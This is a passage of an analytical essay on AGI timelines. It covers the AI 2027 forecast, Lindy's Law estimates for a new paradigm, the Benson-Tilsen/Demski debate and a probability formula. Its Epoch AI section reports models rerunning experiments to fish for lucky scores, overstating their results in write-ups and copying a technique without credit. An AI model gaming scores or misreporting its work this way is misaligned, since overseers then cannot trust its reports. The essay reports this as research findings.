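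The *AI 2027* team's record deserves some weight. Todd cites the team's own estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which made it one of the most accurate forecasts. But the team's method doesn't assess whether a transformer can become a superhuman researcher. The present trend in coding may settle the question by producing one, but if research needs an ability that coding doesn't, the trend could continue for years without reaching that milestone.

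A defender of extrapolation can say that past trends already include new ideas. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, when gains from text prediction alone seemed to be slowing, and they fit a fairly smooth curve in the data. The extrapolation therefore assumes that researchers will keep having ideas of that size at about the same rate. This is plausible for small changes, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that if progress comes to need a sharp departure from pretraining a large model, nobody can predict how much data or computation the replacement will use, and forecasts beyond that point are "quite vacuous".

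### Whether a new method would take long

Scott Alexander argued in May 2026 that people who expect LLMs to fail shouldn't take much comfort from it. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but thinks that paradigm will almost certainly use neural networks and probably deep learning. Critics such as LeCun think the field went wrong with LLMs and transformers, which date from 2017.

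To estimate how long a replacement might take, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about as long again. A common version gives the chance that it ends within the next s years as

s / (t + s)

Transformers were nine years old when he wrote, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010. His figures match this formula.

| Time from 2026 | Chance of an advance as big as the transformer | Chance of an advance as big as deep learning |
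|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 30 years | 77% | 65% |

So even a sceptic should give a 25% chance to a suitably large advance within three to five years, about as long as many LLM enthusiasts expect AGI to take. Alexander emphasises the early part of the distribution, but the same formula gives a 23% chance that an advance as big as the transformer takes more than 30 years.

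He considers the objection that developers would need years to exploit a new idea, as they did between the transformer and ChatGPT. He answers that they spent most of that time scaling up, and that the large computers now exist. This answer is convincing for a method that can use the same chips and data. An agent that has to learn from years of acting in the world would still need those years, or an extremely good simulation.

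He also predicts that a new paradigm will start from the level LLMs reach and progress at the same rate, because laboratories will look for one only when scaling fails. Transformers took over from LSTMs roughly in this way, but text prediction didn't continue from where game-playing agents had stopped, since early language models were far worse at games and far better at other things. And the companies that LeCun, Silver and Sutskever have founded are already looking for a new paradigm, without waiting for LLMs to fail.

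The formula also doesn't account for whether the next paradigm will be the right one. Deep learning was a huge advance on hidden Markov models, but sceptics think it still wasn't enough for general intelligence. Suppose AGI needs three advances the size of the transformer, and researchers pursue them independently and at the same time. If each has a 53% chance of arriving within ten years, the chance of having all three by then is 0.53³, or about 15%.

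This is close to the view of the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas that computers don't contain by default. Evolution found these ideas through an enormous search, and he sees no strong evidence that people have found most of them. He therefore thinks forecasters should spread their probability of AGI over a long period. He gave the laboratories' existing work less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030, whereas Demski put the chance of AGI by then at about 60%.

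Demski agreed that the LLMs of the time were poor at novel work and needed far more data than people. But he pointed out that laboratories had already changed how they trained models twice, by adding training on human ratings in 2022 and on checkable tasks in 2024. Each change raised the limit on how capable a model could become. A model that imitates text is limited by what people write, one trained on ratings is limited by what people can recognise as good, and one trained on checkable tasks is limited by neither. He expected more such changes.

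An observer of the debate compared this to a game of whack-a-mole, in which Demski could always answer the last objection but never the next one. Demski replied that researchers trying to improve AI can work this way, because they can try again after each failure. He also thought that AI without full creativity could still automate enough of the research to speed up the discovery of whatever was missing. Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would more than double the speed of the research that matters. He thought such research depends on ideas that come from long struggle with a subject, and that most researchers never have one.

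Part of their argument was about whether training data contain the missing ideas. Benson-Tilsen said they mostly don't, because mathematicians publish the finished proof and leave out the false starts that came before it. Published proofs do leave these out, but a model trained on problems with checkable solutions makes its own attempts and learns which ones work. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that a model can learn a good deal about discovery this way.

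Those results also undermine an observation both men accepted, that LLMs do badly on truly novel problems. Benson-Tilsen's general reply is that when an LLM does something impressive, people should partly conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. This is sometimes right, as it was with chess, but if he applied it to every success, no performance could count against his view. Byrnes's argument about continual learning is a more specific reason for doubt and doesn't have this problem.

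Demski's confidence was not very stable either. He said his median date for AGI had depended on whom he had talked to most recently. It was decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after conversations with Kokotajlo. He also expected the yearly chance of AGI arriving to fall sharply after 2030, because investment in computing can't keep growing so fast. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, he would take that as some evidence against deep learning.

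### Combining the two probabilities

A forecast of AGI by some date needs two probabilities. Let p be the chance that current methods suffice by that date. Let q be the chance that, if they don't, a new method arrives and succeeds in time. The total is

P = p + (1 − p) · q

Two people who agree with the majority in the AAAI survey might both put p, the probability that LLMs lead to AGI, at 0.1 and still differ by a factor of two on the total probability of AGI. If one puts q, the probability that another approach succeeds if LLMs don't, at 0.3, the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%. If the other puts q at 0.7, the total is 73%.

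The smaller p is, the more the total depends on q. Raising q by 10 percentage points adds 9 points to the total if p is 10%, but only 5 if p is 50%. Someone who accepted Benson-Tilsen's 4% for current methods would need a q of about 58% to reach Demski's 60%. The 76% in the AAAI survey doesn't measure q, and Hassabis's 50% isn't a value of p because it has no date.

Figures for q are easy to overestimate, because q covers several steps. Suppose the date is ten years away. Lindy's Law gives a 53% chance of an advance as big as the transformer. If there is an even chance that it supplies what is missing, and an 80% chance that developers can scale it up in time, q is 0.53 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 21%. With p at 0.1, the total is then 29%. (The second and third figures are guesses.)

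Also, q applies only to worlds in which current methods have failed by the date. In those worlds AGI is probably harder than optimists think and, as Demski expects, investors may have lost interest. Both lower q. But laboratories would have very capable LLMs to help with the search.

### Whether AI will find the new method

In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent a training method by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). They chose a recent technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then asked two models that had not seen the paper on this technique, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

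Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human technique's gain. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times, the figure fell to 15%. Most of Sol's method also seemed to come from earlier work. Fable 5's technique gave no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, both models overstated how good and original their results were.

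The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but neither matched it. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially copying the technique without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several bad results. So part of the difficulty is carrying out an idea once it is known.

By contrast, models of the same generation were solving famous open problems in mathematics. A likely reason for the difference is that a proof is either right or wrong, whereas a training run gives a noisy score that can rise by luck. An AI rewarded for high scores can learn to exploit the noise. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study of two unpublished research questions in which agents also managed all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

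Epoch AI's test is only one case, and it lacks a human comparison. The technique was published because it had worked, and most human researchers with the same instructions and 3,000 GPU-hours might also have failed to find anything as good. But the technique is a modest addition to existing training methods, a much smaller advance than the transformer. If AI can't yet reinvent something that modest, it is unlikely to invent a replacement for the transformer on its own soon, unless its research ability improves as quickly as its coding has.

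AI can also raise q by helping people. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. *Technical primer*, a November 2026 overview from the British government's AI Security Institute, says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. These accounts are compatible, because the few decisions people still make may be the ones that lead to a new method. If METR is right, AI is already making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three years would then produce about five years' worth of research, and the Lindy estimate for an advance as big as the transformer would rise from 25% to 36%. This estimate assumes that AI speeds up the search for new methods as much as it speeds up work on existing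 ones, which Benson-Tilsen denies.
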